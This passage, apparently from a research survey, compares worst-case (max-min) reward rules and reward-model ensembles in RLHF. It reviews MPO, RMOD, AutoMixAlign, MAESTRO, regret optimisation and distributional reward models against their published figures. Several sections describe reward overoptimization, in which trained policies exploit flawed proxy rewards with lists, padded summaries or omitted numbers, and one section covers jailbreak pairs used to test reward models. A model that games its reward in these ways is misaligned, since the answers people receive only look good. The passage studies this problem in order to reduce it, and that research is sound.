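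The doubling also changes the trained policy. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the max-min policy writes the harmless answer 50% of the time before the doubling and 33% after it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that in the extreme case where one reward model's scores are always lower than another's, the policy depends largely on the reward model with the lower scores.

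A common remedy is to subtract the reference model's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the reference model's scores. A result of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation above the reference model's average, whatever units the reward model used. The new scale is still arbitrary. If nearly all the reference model's answers are equally safe, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in safety into large ones.

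For their own method, Wang and colleagues subtract a different quantity:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\big(r_k(x,y')/\beta\big)$$

This equals $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for goal $k$ alone. After subtracting the KL penalty, $\pi_k$ scores zero on its own goal, and any other policy $\pi$ scores $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$. Maximizing the lowest score therefore means finding the policy whose largest KL divergence from any single-goal policy is as small as possible.

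Adding a constant to one reward model no longer has any effect, but changing its units does. In the example, doubling the harmlessness scores now raises the share of harmless answers from 50% to 60%, whereas with raw scores it lowered the share to 33%. The doubled scores produce a more extreme harmlessness policy, and the compromise moves towards it. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a shared scale, but the reward models share only a zero point and can still have different units.

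### Mixing policies that each serve one goal

MPO, short for Mixing Preference Optimization, starts from one trained policy per goal and multiplies their probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm finds them by solving the dual of the max-min problem, which means minimising the average logarithm of the rescaling factor. This requires only sampled answers from the reference model and no further reinforcement learning, but the separate policy for each goal has to stay in memory.

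In a first test on film reviews, with LLaMA 3.2-3B, the algorithm converged to weights of 0.386 for the policy trained on positive reviews and 0.614 for the one trained on short reviews. The mixture balanced the two goals, while a policy trained on a single pooled reward neglected positive sentiment. In earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues with GPT-2, the policy trained on a pooled reward neglected brevity instead.

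The larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B and three goals: helpful, harmless and humorous answers. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and Reward Soups. MaxMin-RLHF was trained on three public reward models with standardised scores. Reward Soups averages the parameters of the single-goal models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference model's. The table shows percentage win rates, excluding ties, and averages calculated from the published figures.

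| KL penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| β = 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| β = 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
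| β = 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

MPO has the highest worst score under both penalties. Its average is 2.4 points lower than that of Reward Soups under the weak penalty and 3.2 points higher under the strong one. The lower average under the weak penalty fits the prediction that worst-case training reduces the average more when the policy can move far from the reference model. But Reward Soups only approximates training on the average reward, and Wang and colleagues report no policy trained directly on that average, so the comparison can't show how much the max-min rule itself lowers the average.

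Under the weak penalty, all three methods also have a helpfulness win rate below 50%, so the judges preferred the reference model's answers. The policy trained for helpfulness alone reached 53.5%. On the worst goal, MPO fell below its starting point, but by less than the alternatives did.

The judges and the training scores sometimes disagree. Under the weak penalty, MPO gave the humorous policy a weight of almost zero. Wang and colleagues say this is because the harmless policy already had a high humour score. But the judges gave the harmless policy only 46.3% for humour and the helpful policy 39.1%, while the mixture, made almost entirely from these two, got 54.1%. Noise may explain some of this disagreement. With 400 prompts, the number used in the film-review test, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is as large as most of the differences between methods.

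An ablation at $\beta=0.5$ shows the trade-off more clearly because it measures learned rewards in standard deviations above the reference model. The full mixture scored 0.05 for helpfulness, 0.18 for harmlessness and 0.19 for humour. Without the helpful policy, the scores were −0.11, 0.28 and 0.29. Including the helpful policy raised the worst score by 0.16 and lowered the average by about 0.01.

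### Taking the minimum while the model writes

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) leaves the language model's parameters alone and applies the max-min rule during generation. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, had the model write an answer in blocks:

1. The model proposes several possible next blocks, 16 blocks of 16 tokens in the main test. A token is a word or part of a word.
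2. For each goal, a value function predicts the final reward if the answer continues from that block.
3. The algorithm searches for the goal weights that solve the max-min problem for these candidates, using the same kind of dual function as MPO.
4. It keeps the block with the highest weighted value and repeats the process.

MPO uses one set of weights for all prompts, while RMOD can change its weights within a sentence, for example by giving more weight to safety when the answer starts to include dangerous details.

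The main test used Gemma-2-2B and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD, which uses max-min weights, reached a worst-case reward of 1.27, compared with 1.12 for the same procedure with equal weights. RMOD with 8 candidates reached 1.13, about the same as equal weights with twice as many. The two methods had almost the same upper bound on their divergence from the reference model (27.7 and 28.1), which makes the comparison fairer than most.

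The advantage was smaller when a separate judge, GPT-4o, rated 1,024 answers for each goal. Son and colleagues counted a win when the lower of an answer's ratings beat the lower of the reference answer's ratings. They also tried the simpler method of generating 16 complete answers and using the reward models to pick one. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Rule for choosing | Blocks of 16 tokens | Complete answers |
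|---|---|---|
| Worst goal | 59.1 | 52.6 |
| Equal weights | 57.6 | 57.0 |
| Helpfulness only | – | 58.5 |
| Harmlessness only | – | 51.1 |

When choosing block by block, RMOD beat equal weights by 1.5 points, about one standard error of a single win rate. When choosing among complete answers, picking the one with the highest minimum score did worse than equal weights by 4.4 points, and worse than ignoring harmlessness. Son and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model. Harmlessness tended to have the lowest score, so the rule relied most on the least reliable reward model. A max-min rule over goals cannot correct for this, because it treats a low score as a real shortfall even when the reward model is wrong.

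It is less clear whether RMOD lowers the average. In a test with five goals from the UltraFeedback dataset, equal weights lowered safety while raising the other four, and RMOD raised safety with what Son and colleagues describe as a minimal trade-off. They show the other scores only in a chart. When they removed safety, RMOD scored higher than equal weights on every remaining goal. With exact optimisation, equal weights would have given the highest average, so errors in the predicted values or choosing one block at a time must have lowered the equal-weights scores.

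A weak KL penalty concentrated the weights on harmlessness, while a strong one left them nearly equal. In the exact solution, however, as the penalty becomes very strong, all the weight goes to the goal with the lowest predicted reward under the reference model. The weights probably stayed nearly equal because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a fixed number of steps, which get smaller as the penalty grows.

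RMOD takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for decoding with equal weights and 0.32 for the model on its own, so almost all of the tenfold slowdown comes from producing and scoring candidates. To avoid this slowdown, Son and colleagues fine-tuned a model on RMOD's answers to 16,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model ran at the original speed and reached a worst-case reward of 1.00. This was lower than the reward from either decoding method but higher than the 0.78 of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on equally weighted rewards.

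### Shifting the data towards the worst task

The worst-case rule can also decide which examples a model learns from. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, give each task its own preference dataset and use the DPO loss in place of a reward model's score. They first train a specialist model on each dataset. The general model $\theta$ then minimises the largest excess loss over the specialists $\theta_i$:

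$$\min_\theta\max_i\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\big\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_i,z),\,0\big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)$ is the model's loss on the preference pair $z$ from dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$. Subtracting the specialist's loss helps with the problem of noisy annotators in group-robust DPO. Once the general model matches the specialist, the excess loss is zero, so a dataset with noisy annotations stops gaining weight. This works less well if a specialist memorises its training pairs, because its loss is then too low to be a realistic target.

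One version of the algorithm samples equally from every dataset and changes each dataset's weight in the loss, while the other changes how often it samples from each dataset. Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on Zephyr-7B with datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. They compared them with DPO on the pooled data, DPO with equal sampling from each dataset, and averaging the parameters of the specialist models.

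The benchmarks have the same scaling problem. All of these methods get their lowest raw score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, so the lowest raw score would never show a failure at coding. The table instead shows the worst change from the starting model on any benchmark, calculated from the published scores, next to the average score. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Helpful + coding: worst change | Average | Helpful + harmless: worst change | Average | All three: worst change | Average |
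|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −12.13 | 35.14 | −1.74 | 49.37 | +0.10 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | −13.57 | 35.47 | +6.87 | 53.21 | −22.20 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | −1.34 | 39.43 | +3.57 | 50.51 | +2.26 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | +1.54 | 41.75 | +7.57 | 53.50 | +4.42 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | +0.15 | 40.19 | +8.24 | 53.81 | +3.20 | 53.18 |

Both versions of AutoMixAlign raise the worst result and the average in all three experiments. Scores also improve on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with the lowest raw scores. The better version scores 18.15, 16.88 and 17.77 on it in the three experiments, compared with 15.23, 15.51 and 12.28 for the best alternative.

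These gains on both measures are possible because the baselines fell far short of the best average. On the coding benchmark MBPP, pooled training scored 37.77 in the first experiment even though its data included coding examples. The starting model had scored 49.90, and a specialist trained only on chatbot conversations scored 44.60. Pooled training damaged coding performance, and AutoMixAlign avoided this. In their introduction, Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 9.42%". That figure comes from the third experiment and is a difference in percentage points from equal sampling, whose coding scores had collapsed. The gain over pooled training in that experiment is 3.43 points. AutoMixAlign needs about twice as much training as one ordinary run because the specialists must be trained too.

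The average can also improve while safety gets worse. In the third experiment, 99.91% of answers on the Toxigen benchmark were non-toxic with pooled data, compared with 95.91% with the reweighting version. Toxic answers thus rose from about one in 1,100 to one in 24, while both the average and the worst change improved. With the resampling version, one in 500 answers was toxic. For a goal such as harmlessness, where rare failures matter most, it can be a mistake to give up even a few points from a score near 100%.

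The two versions can also give different results because they draw their examples differently. Corrado and colleagues combined one safety dataset of 10,000 examples with ten copies of a 250-example coding dataset, and treated each copy as a separate task. The reweighting version drew only one-eleventh of its examples from the safety data and peaked at 90% non-toxic answers. The resampling version shifted its sampling towards the safety data and reached almost 100%.

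### Training for every mix of goals

A developer may also let users choose how much each goal counts. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method in which the prompt contains an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts the percentages towards the mixes that the policy currently serves worst. The worst case is therefore a user's preferred mix of goals, and a user who asks for 100% helpfulness gets no protection for harmlessness.

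Raw scores were a problem here too, because the goal with the larger rewards dominated the adversary's choices. Lee and colleagues replaced the scores with a smoothed rank, roughly the share of other answers in the batch that score lower on that goal. Rescaling each goal's scores to a fixed range instead of ranking them made little difference to the results. The policy still learns from raw rewards, so asking for equal weights can favour the reward model whose scores vary more.

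In tests with LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, MAESTRO performed better on its worst mix than every method it was compared with. It also had the highest preference-weighted score on the two pairs of assistant goals, so the improvement on the worst mix came with no visible loss elsewhere. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time any other method needed. A comparison with three fixed ways of choosing the percentages gives more direct evidence that the adversary helps. Of these three, training mostly on balanced mixes was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

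### Moral principles as rewards

Son and colleagues came closest to applying the minimum to moral principles. They asked the model to comment in one sentence on situations from ValuePrism, a dataset of human values, rights and duties. A separate model, Kaleido, estimated how strongly each comment supported principles such as autonomy, the right to life, justice and the duty of care. RMOD's worst score was higher than that of equal weights for every number of principles tested, up to ten. Both methods did worse as the number of principles grew, which one would expect when a single sentence has to satisfy more demands.

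The scores measure how much a comment supports each principle, whether or not that principle should matter in the situation. For example, a comment about a patient who refuses treatment can get a higher minimum score if it mentions both autonomy and the duty of care, even if it doesn't say what the doctor should do. The test therefore shows that the rule can balance ten scores, but not that it leads to better moral advice.

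Full ethical theories may be harder to balance. *MoralReason* (2025) describes agents trained separately for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, none of them trained to raise the lowest of the three scores. Before training, the model scored 0.207 for each of the first two and 0.586 for virtue ethics. Training for utilitarianism lowered the deontology score to 0.014 and the virtue ethics score to 0.022. The three starting scores add up to 1, so they appear to measure the share of decisions that follow each theory. If so, the max-min ideal would be a third for each theory, and a model could reach it by switching theories from one decision to the next, which no defender of any of the three would recommend.

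### A threshold rule in a released model

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is an older example of a related rule in a widely used model. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with scores between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, they combined the two as follows:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_{\text{safety}}(x,y)&\text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15\\ r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

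This rule can give a very different score from a minimum. On an ordinary prompt, an answer that scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.9 under the rule but 0.2 under a minimum. On a risky prompt, a flat refusal that scores 0.99 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness gets 0.99 under the rule but 0.05 under a minimum. The rule therefore counts helpfulness in full once an ordinary answer is safe enough, but gives the policy no reason to be helpful when a prompt is marked as risky.

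The 0.15 threshold also depends on the scale of the safety model's scores. If a new version gave every answer a slightly higher score, fewer answers would fall below 0.15, and developers would have to reset the threshold. The experiments with MPO, RMOD, AutoMixAlign and MAESTRO all used research models, so they don't show whether developers apply a minimum or a threshold in the models they release today.

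## Experiments that trust the lowest estimate of one reward

Several reward models can also estimate the same quantity, such as how much people would like an answer. Training on the lowest of their scores is a way to guard against overoptimization.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward

People could check whether higher scores still mean better answers, but collecting their ratings at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore put a large "gold" reward model in the place of people. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe the design and build on it:

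1. The gold model scores pairs of answers, and the higher score in each pair decides the label.
2. A smaller proxy reward model learns from these labels.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores alone.
4. The gold model scores the policy's answers at different stages of training.

As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern regardless of the proxy's size or the amount of training data, though larger proxies and more data made it milder.

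The same test can be run without training by using best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers measure how strongly this optimises the reward by the KL divergence, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

This design treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it can test whether a method recovers them from imperfect labels, but not whether people would share them.

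### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

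They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum for each answer, and the mean minus a penalty on disagreement,

$$r(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-c\,\mathrm{Var}_\ell\big[r_\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the five scores and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum penalises disagreement too. For five estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, it lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. If the proxies disagreed equally about every answer, this would lower all scores by about the same amount and leave the ranking alone. The minimum therefore helps only if the proxies disagree more about the answers they overrate.

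With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold reward over a single proxy, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy (70% in the abstract). Since taking the mean also produced gains, much of the benefit comes from having five models rather than from pessimism. Pessimism did help with noisy labels, where the gold reward eventually fell when using the mean but not when using the minimum or the disagreement penalty, even with 12,500 answers to choose from.

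Overoptimization was harder to prevent in PPO training. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest estimate or penalizing disagreement reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The worst-case rule therefore raised average quality in these experiments, because the policy could move further from the reference model before it overoptimized the proxy.

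Using four proxies worked about as well as using five, but using three worked noticeably worse. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five proxies' scores for each answer during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean moved towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, as one would expect if it was exploiting whichever proxy scored them too high.

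### Errors that all the reward models share

The minimum is too high only when every estimate is too high. If five reward models each overrate bad answers 10% of the time, independently, all five overrate the same bad answer once in 100,000 cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the minimum is too high 10% of the time.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how independent reward models' errors are. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. The preference labels came from people. To fix the zero point of the rewards, they added a term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

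The reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two 3-billion-parameter reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

The table shows results of best-of-n sampling with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, which chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers per prompt. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the initial policy.

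| Reward used for choosing | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Taking the minimum of the reward estimates did better than using a single reward model throughout. It trailed the mean by 0.5 to 2.4 points, except on summaries with the smallest reward models, where individual errors are presumably larger and the minimum came out slightly ahead. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall and left it out of their published reinforcement learning results.

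Those results show how much an ensemble can delay overoptimization. The next table gives the average reward that the larger reward model assigned for dialogue after PPO training with 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Shared pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
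| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With one reward model, quality falls once the penalty drops below 0.1. The ensemble with separate pretraining still improves at 0.05 but declines at lower penalties. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean reward, which is more cautious than using the mean alone, makes that ensemble worse at every penalty in the table. At a penalty of 0.025, however, it improves the ensemble with shared pretraining from 0.04 to 0.24, so extra caution does not reliably help or hurt.

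Eisenstein and colleagues then found that about 50% of the policies' dialogue answers were formatted as lists after training, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. Summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids getting any wrong.

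These policies were trained on the mean of the ensemble, and training on the minimum might have worked better in some cases. Only three of the five individual reward models led to a similar share of lists, so the other two might have lowered the minimum score for lists. But the minimum offers no protection when every member's score is too high, and all the members led to longer Reddit summaries and to factual summaries with fewer numbers.

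Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from it. Optimisation pushes the policy into that region, where all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Differences in the labels probably explain part of the contrast with the near-complete success that Coste and colleagues reported. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so an optimiser can't exploit them systematically as it can a shared bias toward long answers. The choice of judge also matters, because PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, detected more overoptimization than the large reward model trained on the same data as the small ones. A gold model that shares the proxies' errors will therefore make every method look safer than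 it is.

### Mixing the worst case with a best guess

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, expected the pure worst case to be too conservative. Their objective combines it with a nominal reward, $\hat r$, the best single guess:

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\lambda\,J_{\hat r}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\ell}J_{r_\ell}(\pi)$$

Here $J_r$ is the average of reward $r$ minus the KL penalty. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary RLHF, and $\lambda=0$ gives the pure worst case. The formula takes the minimum of the averages, but the description of training suggests that the method took the lowest score for each answer, which is stricter.

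The scores come from one reward model with five output heads, each trained on a different fifth of the data. Every head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. This takes much less compute than training five reward models, but the heads share a base model, and ensembles that did so were the less robust kind in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

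Yan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with PPO at six values of $\lambda$ and tested it after 200 and 800 steps. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the average change from the starting model, in percentage points, across the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy.

| Weight on the nominal reward (λ) | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure worst case) | +0.30 | +1.25 |
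| 0.2 | +0.33 | +1.24 |
| 0.4 | +0.56 | +1.30 |
| 0.6 | +0.78 | +1.13 |
| 0.8 | +0.45 | +0.86 |
| 1 (ordinary RLHF) | +0.01 | +0.24 |

Every setting that included the worst case did better than ordinary RLHF at both points, and by a larger margin after the longer run. The published gains over ordinary RLHF at 800 steps, 2.42% for $\lambda=0.4$ and 2.03% for $\lambda=0.6$, appear to be relative. In percentage points they are 1.1 and 0.9.

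The results give little support to the worry about excessive caution. Training on the worst-case reward alone trailed the best mixture by about half a point after 200 steps, but by only 0.05 points after 800. Mixing in the nominal reward seems to have sped up early progress with little effect on the final result.

The largest difference was on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Ordinary RLHF lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5% over 800 steps, while $\lambda=0.6$ raised it to 36.4%. The 4.9-point gap is well beyond the sampling error from the test questions. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the tables give only one result per setting.

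These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and reading, whereas the reward model learned which chatbot answers people prefer, so none of them is a gold reward. Ordinary RLHF might have produced answers that users liked more while making the model worse at mathematics. The experiment shows that pessimism better preserved skills that the reward didn't measure. That is a benefit, but it is indirect evidence about overoptimization.

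Two further tests compared ways of combining the heads' estimates. Training on the minimum did better than training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks and worse on three. Training on the mean gave results between the two, and its performance tended to decline late in training. Yan and colleagues suggest that underrating a good answer does little damage because a prompt usually has other good answers, while overrating a bad one draws the policy towards it.

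In the other test, each head gave random scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After 200 steps, performance fell most with a single random score, less with the minimum of five, and least with a constant reward. This is consistent with the minimum of five such scores varying less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Their mean would vary even less, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so a noisy reward is a reason to combine several scores but not specifically to take the lowest.

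### Regret instead of worst-case value

A worst-case policy can look bad simply because every policy would do badly under the reward the adversary picked. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose measuring regret instead, which is how far a policy's reward falls below that of the best policy for the same reward function.

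They use a single proxy, $\hat r$, and consider every reward function close enough to it. For one prompt with possible answers $i$, a candidate reward $s$ is allowed if its differences from the proxy add up to no more than a budget $\delta$. (The Wasserstein distance in the title measures how far apart two distributions over reward functions are, and for this problem it reduces to the budget.) The two goals are then

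$$\max_\pi\min_s\sum_i\pi_is_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_s\Big[\max_is_i-\sum_i\pi_is_i\Big],\qquad\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$$

for worst-case value and for regret.

For example, two answers have proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and the budget is 2. The table shows how three policies perform.

| Share of the first answer | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 |
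| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst-case rule splits evenly between the two answers, regardless of how the proxy ranks them, because an adversary would subtract the whole budget from whichever answer the policy gives more often. Minimising regret gives the better-scoring answer 75% of the time. With a budget below 1, both rules always give the better-scoring answer. Above 1, its share drops immediately to 50% under the worst-case rule, but falls gradually towards 50% under the regret rule as the budget grows.

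Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the proxy ranks all answers to a prompt correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case policy's. That condition excludes overoptimization, because with a correct ranking, always giving the top-scoring answer is best and no protection is needed. If the second answer in the example is the better one, the even split gives it half the time and the regret policy only a quarter of the time. The theorem explains why worst-case training can be too pessimistic about a good proxy, but experiments are needed to show which rule works better with a flawed one.

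For training, they add a bonus to the proxy reward of high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives. One version gives the bonus to a single sampled answer. The other spreads it over the sample and lets the budget grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the proxy becomes less reliable there. Both build on Shao's GRPO algorithm. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model. The gold standard was a separate reward model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method at its peak gold reward, averaged over five random seeds, with both rewards measured as improvements over the initial policy.

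| Training method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

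Worst-case value came last, with a peak about a third lower than that of unprotected PPO. This supports the claim that this kind of pessimism is excessive, but the result does not apply directly to an ensemble's minimum. The worst-case budget allows any error of a given total size, including errors that no trained reward model would make, whereas an ensemble lowers a score only where its members disagree.

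The case for regret training is weaker than its top result suggests. With the bonus for one answer, it beat worst-case training by 0.38 but did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, which have no such protection. It beat GRPO only with the full method. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also used the gold model to calibrate the budget and choose other settings, though never to update the policy. A developer without a reliable gold model would have to choose these settings another way and might not get the same result.

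Both ensemble rules did worse than PPO here, which seems to contradict the results of Coste and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Coste and colleagues reported the gold reward at the end of training, while Wang, Liu and Blanchet report its peak. An ensemble that prevents a later decline improves only the end-of-training figure. Finding the peak in order to stop there requires a gold reward or fresh human ratings. Performance could still deteriorate under all the methods, including the regret method, if the model moved too far from its starting point.

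*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), another paper on max-min training with imperfect proxies, evaluates policies by their estimated worst-case reward, using eight sampled answers per prompt in its RLHF test. This measures how well training achieved the worst-case goal, but showing whether the answers got better requires an independent measure of quality.

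### A reward model that outputs a distribution

A single reward model can supply a cautious estimate if it gives each answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained such models to deal with what they call hidden context, which is anything that influenced an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on all of the data gets no information about which criterion an annotator used.

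They prove that an ordinary reward model then ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This ranking compresses strong preferences, as pooling annotator groups does, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can rank above a refusal.

One version of their method gives each answer $y$ a normal distribution of scores with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

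$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_1)^2+\sigma(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores and so allows distributions of any shape. In both, a cautious user can rank answers by the 0.01 quantile, which for a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. If a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful answer has 0.5 and 1.5, the harmful answer leads on the mean, but the refusal leads on the quantile by −1.2 to −3.0.

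The spread reflects annotators who judged by different standards, so unlike the spread of an ensemble, it would remain even with unlimited data. The low quantile thus resembles a minimum over separate goals, except that nobody has to label which goal each comparison served.

To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response to each with a jailbroken one. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these pairs in which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of ordinary test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators found more helpful. The table shows both percentages.

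| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

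Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since ranking by the mean gave a higher jailbreak rate than the ordinary reward model. Ranking by the low quantile did help, and with the categorical version it cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%. On harmless prompts, both versions that use the low quantile are about 2 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, which is true of the categorical model when compared with ranking by its own mean. The 2-point loss is small for such a reduction in jailbreaks, and much smaller than the loss from training on harmlessness alone, which leaves the reward model no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

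The experiment tested a reward model on pairs of finished responses, without training a policy against its scores. Training a policy on the low quantile would favour answers with a high mean and a small spread, and could produce harmful ones whose spread the reward model underestimates. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, too, the reward models looked equally good on fixed pairs, and their differences showed only under optimisation.

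*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) reuses the jailbreak rate and helpfulness accuracy to compare several reward-learning methods, so its comparisons have the same limit. A direct test would be to train one policy on the mean and another on the low quantile, then have people or an independent model judge their answers to jailbreaks and ordinary questions. This would also differ from CVaR training of a policy, because the quantile here is taken over possible scores for one answer, while CVaR is taken over the range of answers the policy gives.

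## Evidence on training stability

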